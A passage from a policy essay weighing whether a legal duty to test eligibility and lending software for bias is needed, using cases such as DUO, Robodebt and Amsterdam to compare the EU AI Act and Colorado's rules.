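The cases give this side a good argument. Existing law produced every result in the table without a definition of AI. The AI Act would probably have missed DUO's points table, BOSCO and Robodebt's income averaging, because people wrote the rules in all three.

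Consumer advocates answer that existing law works too late. EPIC, one of the groups behind the Deloitte complaint, and two others asked Colorado for stronger rules in October 2026. The dates support their argument, since DUO's score was used for eleven years before journalists exposed it, and Tennessee's system for five before the court ruled. A refused applicant sees only one letter and cannot compare thousands of decisions. The agency or lender can, but has little reason to unless the law requires it.

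The court cases show how long a fault in eligibility software can last, but they don't show how common faults are, because a system that works well never reaches a court. A testing duty would also apply to agencies whose software is sound, so its cost matters.

The basic test takes little work. The random review of refusals for the heating grant needed 600 cases. If each takes an hour and a half, the time the British government claimed for a Universal Credit case, that is 900 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. By comparison, DUO's refunds and compensation will cost about 141 million euros. The AI Act also requires documentation, registration and logs, which take more work, and the cases offer less support for requiring them. Earnest, for example, allegedly did not use its certification policy.

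Testing has limits too. Robodebt continued for years under heavy public criticism, so another report might not have stopped it. No AI law required Amsterdam to test its model, but the city did so, found bias and cancelled the project.

The evidence supports a duty to compare results across groups and review a random sample of refusals, however cases are decided. Neither new regime imposes such a duty. Europe requires bias checks but excludes most software that runs on hand-written rules, while Colorado covers such software but no longer requires anyone to look for discrimination. The written self-evaluations under the Age Discrimination Act regulations came closer, because federally funded organisations had to do them whether they decided cases by computer or on paper.
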